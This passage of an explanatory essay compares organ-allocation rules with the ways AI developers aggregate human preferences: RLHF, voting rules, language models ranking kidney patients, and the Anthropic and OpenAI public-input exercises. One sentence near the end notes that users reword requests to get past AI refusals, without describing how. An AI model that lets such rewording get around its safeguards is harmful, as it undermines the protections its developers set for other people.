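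Rewards of this kind also make survey answers about weights harder to interpret. Anagnostides and colleagues report that participants in a preliminary exercise for hearts gave previous living donors a weight of 13.9%. They argue that the weight should be zero if the only question is how to share out a fixed supply of hearts. A positive weight makes more sense if it encourages people to donate kidneys or parts of their livers. People could choose the same weight because they think donors deserve gratitude or because they want more donors, but only the second group should lower it if evidence shows that the reward doesn't change behaviour.

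Patients can also respond by registering at more than one hospital, which the US rules permit. Only 2.16% of adult heart candidates did so between 2010 and 2024, but 80% of them got a transplant, compared with 73% of the others. Their hospitals were 379 nautical miles apart on average, so they needed money for a second evaluation and a way to arrive quickly when a heart became available. The difference in transplant rates may exaggerate the benefit of a second registration, since patients who die soon after joining the list have no time to register elsewhere.

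### Organs offered out of order

A procurement organization may depart from the match run if it thinks an organ will spoil before it reaches a willing hospital. It can then offer the organ straight to a hospital likely to accept it, bypassing everyone in between. This used to happen with about 1% of organs. Anagnostides and colleagues collected the later figures from other research and from investigations by *The New York Times*:

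| | Share placed out of order |
|---|---|
| Kidneys, 2020 | 2% |
| Kidneys, 2023 | 18% |
| All organs, 2023 | about 19% |
| All organs, 2024 | 20% |
| All organs, early 2026 | 9% |

They blame much of the rise on another rule. Since 2021, federal regulators have monitored each procurement organization more closely for wasted organs. Working down a long list risks losing the organ and damaging the organization's record, while calling a hospital it knows will probably place the organ quickly. The hospital and its patients also benefit. Anagnostides and colleagues cite studies finding that these patients tend to be better off than the people they overtake.

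Procurement organizations defend the practice as a way to prevent waste, and for some organs it surely does. If hundreds of patients' doctors have refused a kidney, giving it to the 400th person on the list is better than discarding it. Anagnostides and colleagues doubt that the practice prevents waste in general, because the number of discarded organs rose over the same period. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because closer monitoring may also have led organizations to recover more organs of doubtful quality. That would increase both discards and out-of-order placements, and discards might have risen further without the practice. A better test would compare similar kidneys that organizations offered in and out of order.

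Federal officials began to scrutinise the practice in 2025, and HRSA paused the work on composite scores because of it. The fall to 9% suggests that organizations could have avoided many of the earlier departures, or at least that they could avoid them once someone was checking. It doesn't show what happened to the organs they would otherwise have placed that way.

Procurement organizations are still under pressure to place organs. A Florida judge has allowed a federal rule meant to remove poor performers to go ahead, according to Law360's *Organ Procurement Rule Could Spur 'Perverse Incentives'*. An organization that fears closure has even more reason to avoid wasting organs, so regulators will have to keep monitoring how it does so.

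Anagnostides and colleagues would replace discretion with a fixed trigger, such as the time an organ has spent without a blood supply, and send the resulting offer to every hospital within a certain distance. This would make favouritism harder. But an organization that wanted to skip the list could still make its first offers slowly until the trigger was reached, so someone would also need to check the timing of those offers.

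Hospitals face a similar pressure from public ratings of their patients' survival. Data collection periods for the ratings end in April and October, and Anagnostides and colleagues found that hospitals accepted more hearts and did more transplants in May. They suggest that some hospitals may put off risky operations until a new period starts. The effect is small, and they don't point to a similar jump after the October deadline. They accept that it needs a more rigorous test.

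### When a region would do better alone

Whole regions can have the same doubts about sharing as hospital A. *Dynamic Pooling and Regional Participation in Deceased-Donor Organ Allocation* (Okada, 2026) models regions that can either keep their own donors' organs or share one waiting list. Patients and organs arrive at random, some patients die waiting, and an organ goes to waste if no compatible patient is waiting when it arrives.

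In this model, sharing saves organs that would have found no local patient, which can benefit everyone. It also moves organs from regions with many donors to regions with few, which benefits the receiving regions at the expense of the others. Okada asks for a rule that leaves no region worse off than it would be without sharing, a condition economists call a participation constraint.

In one example, region 1 gets one organ for every two new patients, and region 2 gets one for every 30. Some patients in each region would benefit twice as much from a transplant as others. A shared list that ranks patients by benefit alone sends so many organs to region 2 that region 1 would do better on its own. Okada proposes a lottery when patients register. It ranks about 46% of region 1's lower-benefit patients above region 2's higher-benefit patients, which is just enough for region 1 to do as well as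 it would on its own.

However, a region's average can hide losses for some of its patients. Under this solution, region 1's lower-benefit patients have a 17% chance of a transplant, compared with 26% if the region kept its own organs. Gains for its higher-benefit patients offset this loss in the region's average. Protecting each group separately is possible but reduces the total benefit across both regions by 4.4%.

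Okada also applied the model to 2023 data on kidneys in the 11 US transplant regions. A single list that treated all patients alike raised transplants by 2.58% but left four regions worse off. An adjusted list achieved the same gain without leaving any region worse off. Because the model treats all kidneys and patients as interchangeable, dividing the transplants differently among regions doesn't change the total. The model also assumes that any patient has a 20% chance of being compatible with any kidney. Okada presents the results as an illustration of how regions' interests can conflict, and the figures are not forecasts.

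It is harder to decide whether a region is entitled to what it would have had alone. The participation constraint treats organs as belonging to the place where the donor died. That is realistic for countries, which can refuse to join a shared scheme or leave it. It fits the United States badly, because hospitals there have no rival national system to join, and the liver dispute showed that priority based on geography needs some other justification.

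### Answering a survey to get a result

People can also respond strategically before a rule exists, when the network asks them what the rule should be. Suppose ten people each propose a weight for urgency and the network takes the average. Nine propose 20. The tenth wants an average of 25 and can get it by proposing 70, whereas an honest answer of 25 would raise the average only to 20.5.

Anagnostides and colleagues warn that hospitals and patients have reasons to do this in exercises like the one for the lung score. A hospital that expects to gain from wider sharing might play down distance, and patients might exaggerate the importance of whatever would help them. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which they cite, any voting rule for choosing among three or more options can reward a dishonest vote, unless one voter decides everything or some options can never win. Taking the median instead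 of the average would defeat the tenth person in this example, but it is harder to apply to several weights that must add up to 100.

There is no direct evidence that anyone did this in the lung exercise. Procurement professionals cared more about efficient placement than other groups did, but they also know more about what goes wrong when an organ has to travel. Their answers would look the same whether they were doing this or drawing on that knowledge.

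The researchers' larger objection is that such exercises should instead ask people which outcomes they want, such as fewer deaths or more equal access, and leave the weights to software like the MIT team's. This has some appeal because a person asked how much priority a balloon pump should bring would probably picture a very sick patient, not the thousands of treatment decisions that the answer might change. But people also have views about who deserves priority that aren't only about outcomes, as the arguments over children and living donors showed. And to find the right weights, the software would need to predict how hospitals will respond to them, which the network failed to do for hearts in 2018.

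## What carries over to general AI systems

Developers of general AI systems, such as chatbots, also have to decide whose values their systems act on. They first train a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, to continue text, and then train it further, often on people's opinions of its answers. Freedman and colleagues' kidney exchange algorithm applied much the same mathematics to a far smaller task, so it is a useful test of what the method can and can't do.

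### The same formula

In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see two answers to the same request and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to fit a reward model, which gives any answer a score r, and then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. The reward model commonly assumes that

P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

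This is the Bradley-Terry model, with e^r in place of each patient profile's score p. The kidney researchers needed eight scores and had about 2,000 comparisons for each profile. A reward model has to score answers that nobody has compared, so it must also generalise from one text to another.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists several faults of the formula in this setting. It doesn't allow for ties, it assumes that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, and it reduces every quality of an answer to one number. Reward models also tend to give longer answers higher scores.

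Forcing people to choose between answers they find equally good can make a trivial difference look important, as in the kidney surveys. If they tend to pick the longer answer, the reward model will score longer answers higher. Developers could let people record a tie, and versions of the formula that allow this have existed since the 1960s. But a tie can mean that the answers are equally good or that they differ in ways a person can't weigh against each other, and a tie button doesn't distinguish between the two.

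More seriously, the scores don't measure how much a choice matters, and neither did the kidney scores. Suppose 95% of people prefer an answer with tidier formatting, while 60% prefer one that includes a safety warning. The formula sets the scores 2.9 apart in the first case and 0.4 apart in the second. Formatting then counts for seven times as much as the warning, even if the warning matters far more to the few people who need it.

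Freedman and colleagues guarded against this by using the scores only to break ties between solutions with the most transplants. A chatbot has no equivalent number to protect first, and the nearest thing is a set of fixed rules. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes how the company's public document on model behaviour separates hard rules, which users and developers can't override, from defaults, which they can. The hard rules resemble the exchange's first stage because they are meant to hold whatever people prefer. However, training can't guarantee that a language model will follow a rule, whereas a solver can guarantee that an exchange gives up no transplants.

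### Whose preferences the score represents

Pooling the choices of people who disagree also means choosing a voting system. Suppose 60 people rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and 40 rank them B, C, A.

| Comparison | Votes for the first answer | Votes for the second |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 60 | 40 |
| A and C | 60 | 40 |
| B and C | 100 | 0 |

A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, and everyone prefers B to C. But if everyone judges every pair, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are 1.00 for A, 1.36 for B and 0.29 for C, so B comes first. The model predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, when in fact 60% prefer A to B. B comes first because of its unanimous win over C, and A would come first if C were left out.

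*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) explains that standard RLHF behaves like the Borda count, a voting rule that favors options with a high average rank. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) adds that such rules are vulnerable to "clone effects", in which adding similar options can change the winner.

The kidney scores had the same property, and they ranked the profiles in the same order as the share of comparisons each had won. But the researchers asked about every pair from a fixed list of eight profiles. A chatbot's possible answers are practically endless, and the ones people compare come from a model that changes during training. An accident in the choice of alternatives could therefore affect a reward model more easily than it could affect the kidney scores.

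B may still be the better answer, since everyone ranks it first or second, while 40 people rank A last. Choosing between the majority's first choice and a broadly acceptable compromise is a value judgement, and a developer who picks the standard formula makes it, perhaps without noticing. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls this a "hidden social welfare function", meaning an unstated rule for combining people's interests. The survey also notes that a popular method that trains directly on the choices, without a separate reward model, has the same problem.

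*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites work by Hollender and Kraiczy showing that giving some comparisons more weight during fitting can fix part of this by making the scores respect majorities. But reweighting can't recover information that the comparisons never contained. If half of the people rank the answers A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, every pair splits 50–50. Every pair would also split 50–50 if everyone chose at random, but B is a sensible compromise only in the first case. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), pairwise choices alone can't identify such groups, and researchers need rankings of at least three answers.

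Freedman's second kidney algorithm dealt with disagreement by drawing an opinion at random for each kidney. This resembles random dictatorship, a voting rule that picks one voter at random and does what that voter wants. The rule's main attraction is that nobody can gain by lying about their preferences, and such lying is a concern for AI developers as well as transplant networks. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses random dictatorship as its main example of a method that resists manipulation by the people who supply the feedback. The paper also describes a proposal by Kleine Buening and colleagues that fits a separate model to each person's answers and takes the median.

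Only one patient can have a given kidney, so people who disagree about who should get it need a common rule. Chatbots don't have to ration their answers, and two users who want different tones can both have them. This difference is the best reason to doubt that any of the lessons from organ allocation carry over to chatbots. But a common rule is still necessary where an answer affects other people, as with instructions for a weapon or mass political persuasion, and for the default behaviour that most users never change.

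### How language models choose between kidney patients

A hospital or a patient might ask a language model who should get the kidney instead of surveying people. *Who Gets the Kidney?* tested how language models would answer by giving nine of them questions that people had already answered in the surveys by Freedman, McElfresh, Boerstler and their colleagues. The models, released between early 2024 and mid-2025, were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro, 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and R1, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B.

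In the first test, patients differed in age, drinking and number of dependents. When only age or drinking differed, the models generally chose the younger patient or the lighter drinker, as most people did. Their choices about dependents were less predictable. Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured patients with fewer dependents, while GPT-4o and both DeepSeek models favoured those with more, but only when nothing else differed.

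Differences in priorities were clearer when the models judged all 28 pairs of Freedman and colleagues' eight profiles. Every model agreed with people about the top two and bottom two profiles. For the profiles in between, many models gave more weight to drinking than to age, while people did the reverse. The DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, and Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker, whereas people's choices had been less rigid.

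On the pairs of patients that Boerstler and colleagues designed to be hard, most models often chose the patient most people rejected. The models gave more weight than people did to years of life gained and working hours after the transplant, and less to waiting time and obesity. A developer who tested only the easy pairs would have concluded that the models shared the public's values.

The models' answers also varied much less than people's. In the first test, 17.3% of people's answers went to the less popular patient in a pair. When the researchers asked each model the same questions 60 times, the equivalent figure ranged from 0.2% for Llama 3.3 to 6.2% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. One person would also be fairly consistent, but a single model may advise thousands of hospitals or patients, in which case a view that 17% of people hold would almost disappear from the advice.

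The models hardly ever chose to flip a coin, even when the researchers reworded the option as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information". Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the coin flip most often, but still much less often than people did.

The researchers then tried to correct the differences by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on new examples. They used 30 choices from each of 132 people and tested whether four small open models could predict ten more choices by each person. These are the percentages they got right:

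| Model | Must choose a patient: before | After | May flip a coin: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 54.3 | 69.3 | 40.9 | 57.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.9 | 73.6 | 45.9 | 59.4 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 58.0 | 76.7 | 45.2 | 65.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.1 | 72.1 | 41.4 | 56.4 |
| Decision tree (no language model) | – | 77.6 | – | 64.4 |

Fine-tuning clearly helped, and 3,960 examples is a small number by the field's standards. But a decision tree, a simple set of if-then rules fitted to the same data, did about as well as the best language model and is much easier to inspect. The language model had no advantage for a decision with three known attributes. It might have one where nobody can list the attributes in advance, but this test couldn't show that.

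After fine-tuning, the models did flip coins, but in more than 60% of the cases where they did, the person had chosen a patient. They also missed more than 75% of people's flips. *Who Gets the Kidney?* treats this as a failure to learn when indecision is appropriate. That may be too harsh, because the models had no information about whose answer they were predicting. If 30% of people would flip a coin for any given pair of patients, a model that flipped at the same rate would still disagree with the person in 70% of its flips.

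### Newer models and the blameless patient

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026), a follow-up study, found that indecision, absent in earlier models, was common in newer ones. It tested 12 models from the Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Llama families, including GPT-5.4 mini and Llama 4 Scout. Seven of them ran both with and without a reasoning mode, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, making 19 versions in all.

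In each scenario, patient A had no harmful habits, while patient B had drunk heavily, smoked or used drugs but had since stopped. In an earlier study, 67.6% of people gave the kidney to A, 3.2% gave it to B, and the rest left the decision to chance. Most of the models left it to chance nearly every time, but Llama 4 Scout almost always chose A. Versions with reasoning chose A in 9.4% of their answers, and those without it in 24.7%.

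In a similar set of scenarios, the models rated patients like B about as responsible for their habits as people did, averaging 4.43 out of 5 compared with 4.42. But they rated choosing by habits as more unfair than people did, at 5.6 out of 7 compared with 3.9. They were also much more lenient than people if B couldn't have known about the risk.

Hosseini and colleagues attribute the contrast with the 2025 results to the scenario. The patients in this scenario were identical except for a habit that the models did not count, whereas the patients in the earlier pairs differed in several ways. Rewording the random option as "flip a coin" made no difference. The use of newer models may also explain part of the contrast.

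The researchers think the models have a stable commitment to fairness, partly because the models' written reasoning usually acknowledged patient B's responsibility before setting it aside. But developers also train models to avoid answers that look discriminatory, which could produce the same reasoning. Either way, a doctor who saw the model acknowledge a patient's responsibility might wrongly expect it to recommend the other patient.

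It is harder to say who is wrong. The models disagree with two-thirds of the people surveyed, but neither the US nor the UK kidney exchange deducts points for drinking, and many ethicists would approve of that. The exchanges would also fail a test that counts every disagreement with the majority as misalignment.

Agreement on single pairs also doesn't guarantee a usable ranking. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, asked Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models which of two people should have priority for homelessness services or emergency care. They then counted circular triads, in which the model puts A before B, B before C and C before A:

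consistency = 1 − (circular triads / largest possible number of circular triads)

A judge who never prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A scores 1. When the list of people is long, a judge who flips a coin for every pair scores about 0, because about a quarter of all triads will be circular in this way.

Pokharel and colleagues also measured whether repeated runs gave the same final ranking. Llama had the fewest circular preferences, but Qwen's rankings changed least from run to run. The two measures can disagree because a model could be perfectly consistent within each run but produce a different ranking each time. Neither measure would detect consistent prejudice.

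A composite score gives the same patient the same number each time, so it has neither problem. That is a good reason to leave the ranking to a formula and to use a language model, if at all, only to help write or explain the allocation rule.

### Asking the public about AI behaviour

AI companies have also asked the public directly. Their two best-documented exercises were larger than the US lung exercise, but the companies still made the final decisions.

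| | US lung score | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2020 | 2023 | 2025 |
| Participants | 196 volunteers | 1,002 US adults | About 1,000 people in 19 countries |
| Task | Compare goals for ranking patients | Propose rules and vote on them | Rank four answers to each request |
| What it fed into | Weights, which a committee revised | An experimental model | Changes to a public document |
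| Who had the final say | The transplant network's board | The company | The company |

Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project invited members of the public to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023). *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that participants resembled the US adult population in age, gender, income and geography, except that the researchers screened out people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators cut the list to 275 statements by removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and ones the method couldn't implement, such as "The AI should report illegal activity".

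The researchers sorted participants into two groups by how they had voted, and scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' rates of agreement. Suppose 99% of a group of 900 agree with a statement, but only 50% of a group of 100 do. Overall support is 94%, but the score is 0.495, below the cut-off of about 0.72. Because either group can nearly veto a rule, this method protects minorities more strongly than the lung exercise, which counted six groups equally. The researchers set the cut-off to keep the 95 top-scoring ideas from the public, matching the 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's existing "constitution", the list of principles it used in training.

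Huang and colleagues then trained one model on the public's principles and another on the company's. The public model showed less bias on nine social dimensions and performed equally well on language, mathematics and helpfulness. On contentious topics, it was more likely to recast the question positively than to refuse. The researchers acknowledge that they had no direct measure of whether a model follows its principles, so lower bias doesn't prove that the public model followed the participants' principles.

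In January 2026, Anthropic published a new 79-page constitution. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) credits company staff, outside reviewers and several Claude models. In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri objects that it never mentions the public experiment and adopts none of its lessons, although the public's principles had overlapped with the company's by only about half. He also points out that the constitution doesn't cover some specialised models, including ones for military use.

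The experiment may have had some influence despite the missing reference, but readers can't tell which of the public's ideas Anthropic considered and why it rejected the others. The lung committee at least published its participants' weights beside its own, even if its briefing paper later misreported them.

By the time OpenAI released an updated Model Spec in February 2025, it had run pilot studies with around 1,000 people. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), participants ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 requests on sensitive subjects and explained their choices. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time, and disagreed most about political content, sexual content and criticism of pseudoscience.

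OpenAI acknowledges that the 80% figure may overstate how well the document matched people's views. The ranking model had learned from human preferences during training, so its rankings could have matched participants' rankings even where the document was vague.

OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals and reviewed them internally. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the company clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience. It refused to allow more political content tailored to particular people, despite substantial support, because of the risk of mass targeting. It also put off allowing erotica for adults.

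OpenAI had a reasonable case for overruling participants about targeted political content. They judged one answer at a time and couldn't see what effect millions of such answers might have, just as lung participants couldn't see the simulated deaths. But the lung committee had numbers that outsiders could dispute, whereas OpenAI cited a risk that its survey data couldn't measure. The company also didn't check its final wording with participants. It did publish the data, so others can draw their own conclusions.

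### Recording people's reasons

As the kidney surveys showed, choices alone don't reveal people's reasons. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) addressed the same gap in OpenAI's data. Participants had also rated criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10 and could write their own. After cleaning, the dataset contained about 15,000 criteria for 986 requests.

In a follow-up with 982 people, scores based on these criteria correctly predicted a person's preference between two new answers slightly more than 60% of the time. They matched the crowd's overall order on about 75% of pairs. Both rates are better than chance but leave a lot of disagreement unexplained.

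The researchers also made a shorter version with up to four compatible criteria per request. One request came from a manager who wanted to avoid hiring women without being sued. In the full list, some participants wanted the model to make a clear moral objection and others wanted a neutral tone. The short list includes neither and tells the model to warn about legal risks and challenge stereotypes. The shorter version is easier to use but no longer shows the disagreement, and Hitzig and colleagues say it often reflects the dominant views among participants.

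Anthropic (2026) later published a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans. The leading hope for AI was curing diseases, which 48% put in their top three, and the most common fear was job loss, at 64%. A sample of that size can compare states and small groups far better than a sample of 1,000 can. But knowing that people fear losing their jobs doesn't tell a developer how a chatbot should answer an employer who wants help replacing staff. Anthropic has also been talking with outside groups about the moral formation of its models. Lawfare asked whether outsiders who examine the constitution will have any real authority to amend it.

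### What a general assistant lacks

The lung score uses only a few attributes, so the committee could calculate how many nautical miles a day of expected life was worth. Nobody can calculate a similar exchange rate between honesty and kindness in a long document. OpenAI notes that its participants judged answers without weighing one principle against another. Yet the lung participants found trade-offs hardest to express, even with six attributes.

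An allocation algorithm also makes only one kind of decision, so researchers can ask people about that exact decision. A chatbot gets many kinds of requests, such as requests for medical advice, business plans and poems. Any set of test requests is therefore a small sample, and whoever chooses them influences the result. This weakens the case for copying the surveys but strengthens the case for asking people about general rules and their reasons, which can apply to cases nobody tested.

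A statute sets the aims of transplant policy and rules out some reasons for it, even popular ones. Patients could sue when the liver committee's boundaries lacked a lawful justification. AI companies must obey general laws, but they write their own statements of values and can change them. Abiri calls the lack of a democratic body with the authority to set these principles a "political community deficit". Being able to switch chatbots gives users some protection that US patients, who have only one national waiting list, lack, but it does less for people who are affected by a chatbot they never use.

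Measurement may be the biggest obstacle. The transplant network could count transplants by blood type, which is how it discovered that its lung score was harming type O patients. A chatbot's effects are spread over private conversations, often with no record of what happened next. OpenAI says it has published tests of whether its models follow the Model Spec. These tests are useful, but they would miss a problem like the lung score's, where the software followed the written policy exactly and the policy was wrong.

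AI companies can revise their documents more quickly than the kidney committee, which took ten years. But a new lung allocation weight applies exactly as written to every later match run, while a new sentence in the Model Spec doesn't affect a model's behaviour until the model is trained to follow it. OpenAI says that training may lag behind the text, can't cover every situation and sometimes generalises in unintended ways. After a revision, a developer therefore has to check both whether the new rule is good and whether the model follows it.

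People also change their behavior in response to both kinds of system. Hospitals withheld easily matched pairs from kidney exchanges, and users reword requests to get past an AI system's refusal. Testing a rule only on past requests would miss this, just as re-running old kidney pools missed the hospitals' withholding.

### Should AI systems follow preferences at all?

Some researchers think the remedy for these problems is a better way to combine preferences. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), Vincent Conitzer, Rachel Freedman and colleagues draw on social choice theory, the study of how groups can turn individual views into a joint decision. They argue that anyone who trains a model on many people's feedback is already combining preferences, so it is better to do it openly, with a method whose properties are known. Conitzer and Freedman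 had both worked on the kidney exchange algorithm.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* makes the connection exact for the special case where each person's view of an outcome is a weighted sum of its features. Aligning an AI system with a group is then a problem in "linear social choice". In effect, each person has their own composite score, and the designer must combine the scores.

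Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues reject that starting point in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). They argue that preferences are a poor stand-in for values, because people construct preferences on the spot from reasons that their choices don't record, and because some values can't be placed on a single scale. They propose that an AI system should instead meet standards suited to its role, such as that of a general assistant, and that the people it affects should agree on those standards.

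In the kidney interviews, many people used thresholds and some changed their minds, which supports the first part of this criticism. But more flexible models can represent thresholds, so the interviews are stronger evidence against linear scores than against preferences in general.

Supporters of social choice can also reply that agreeing on standards doesn't avoid the problem, because people disagree about what a good assistant should do and someone has to settle the disagreement. Anthropic's participants voted on rules instead of answers, but the method for choosing the winning rules was still a voting system. The lung committee also took a vote, after months of exchanging reasons.

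Critics reply that voting takes people's views as they are, while discussion can change them and at least lets those who lose ask for a reason they could accept. Huang and colleagues describe a similar divide in democratic theory between counting preferences and deliberating. They hoped to combine the two by choosing a voting platform where participants could also propose rules, but nobody had to answer an objection before voting.

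People who want AI systems to follow preferences and people who want them to follow standards would approach the case of the patient with a history of heavy drinking differently. The first group would start from the two-thirds of people who gave the kidney to the other patient, and might then adjust for the minority. The second would ask whether a body that allocates organs may punish past behaviour at all. Congress, the courts and the transplant network have some authority to answer that question for organ allocation. For a chatbot, the company that trains it currently decides both what the standard is and whether to ask anyone else.
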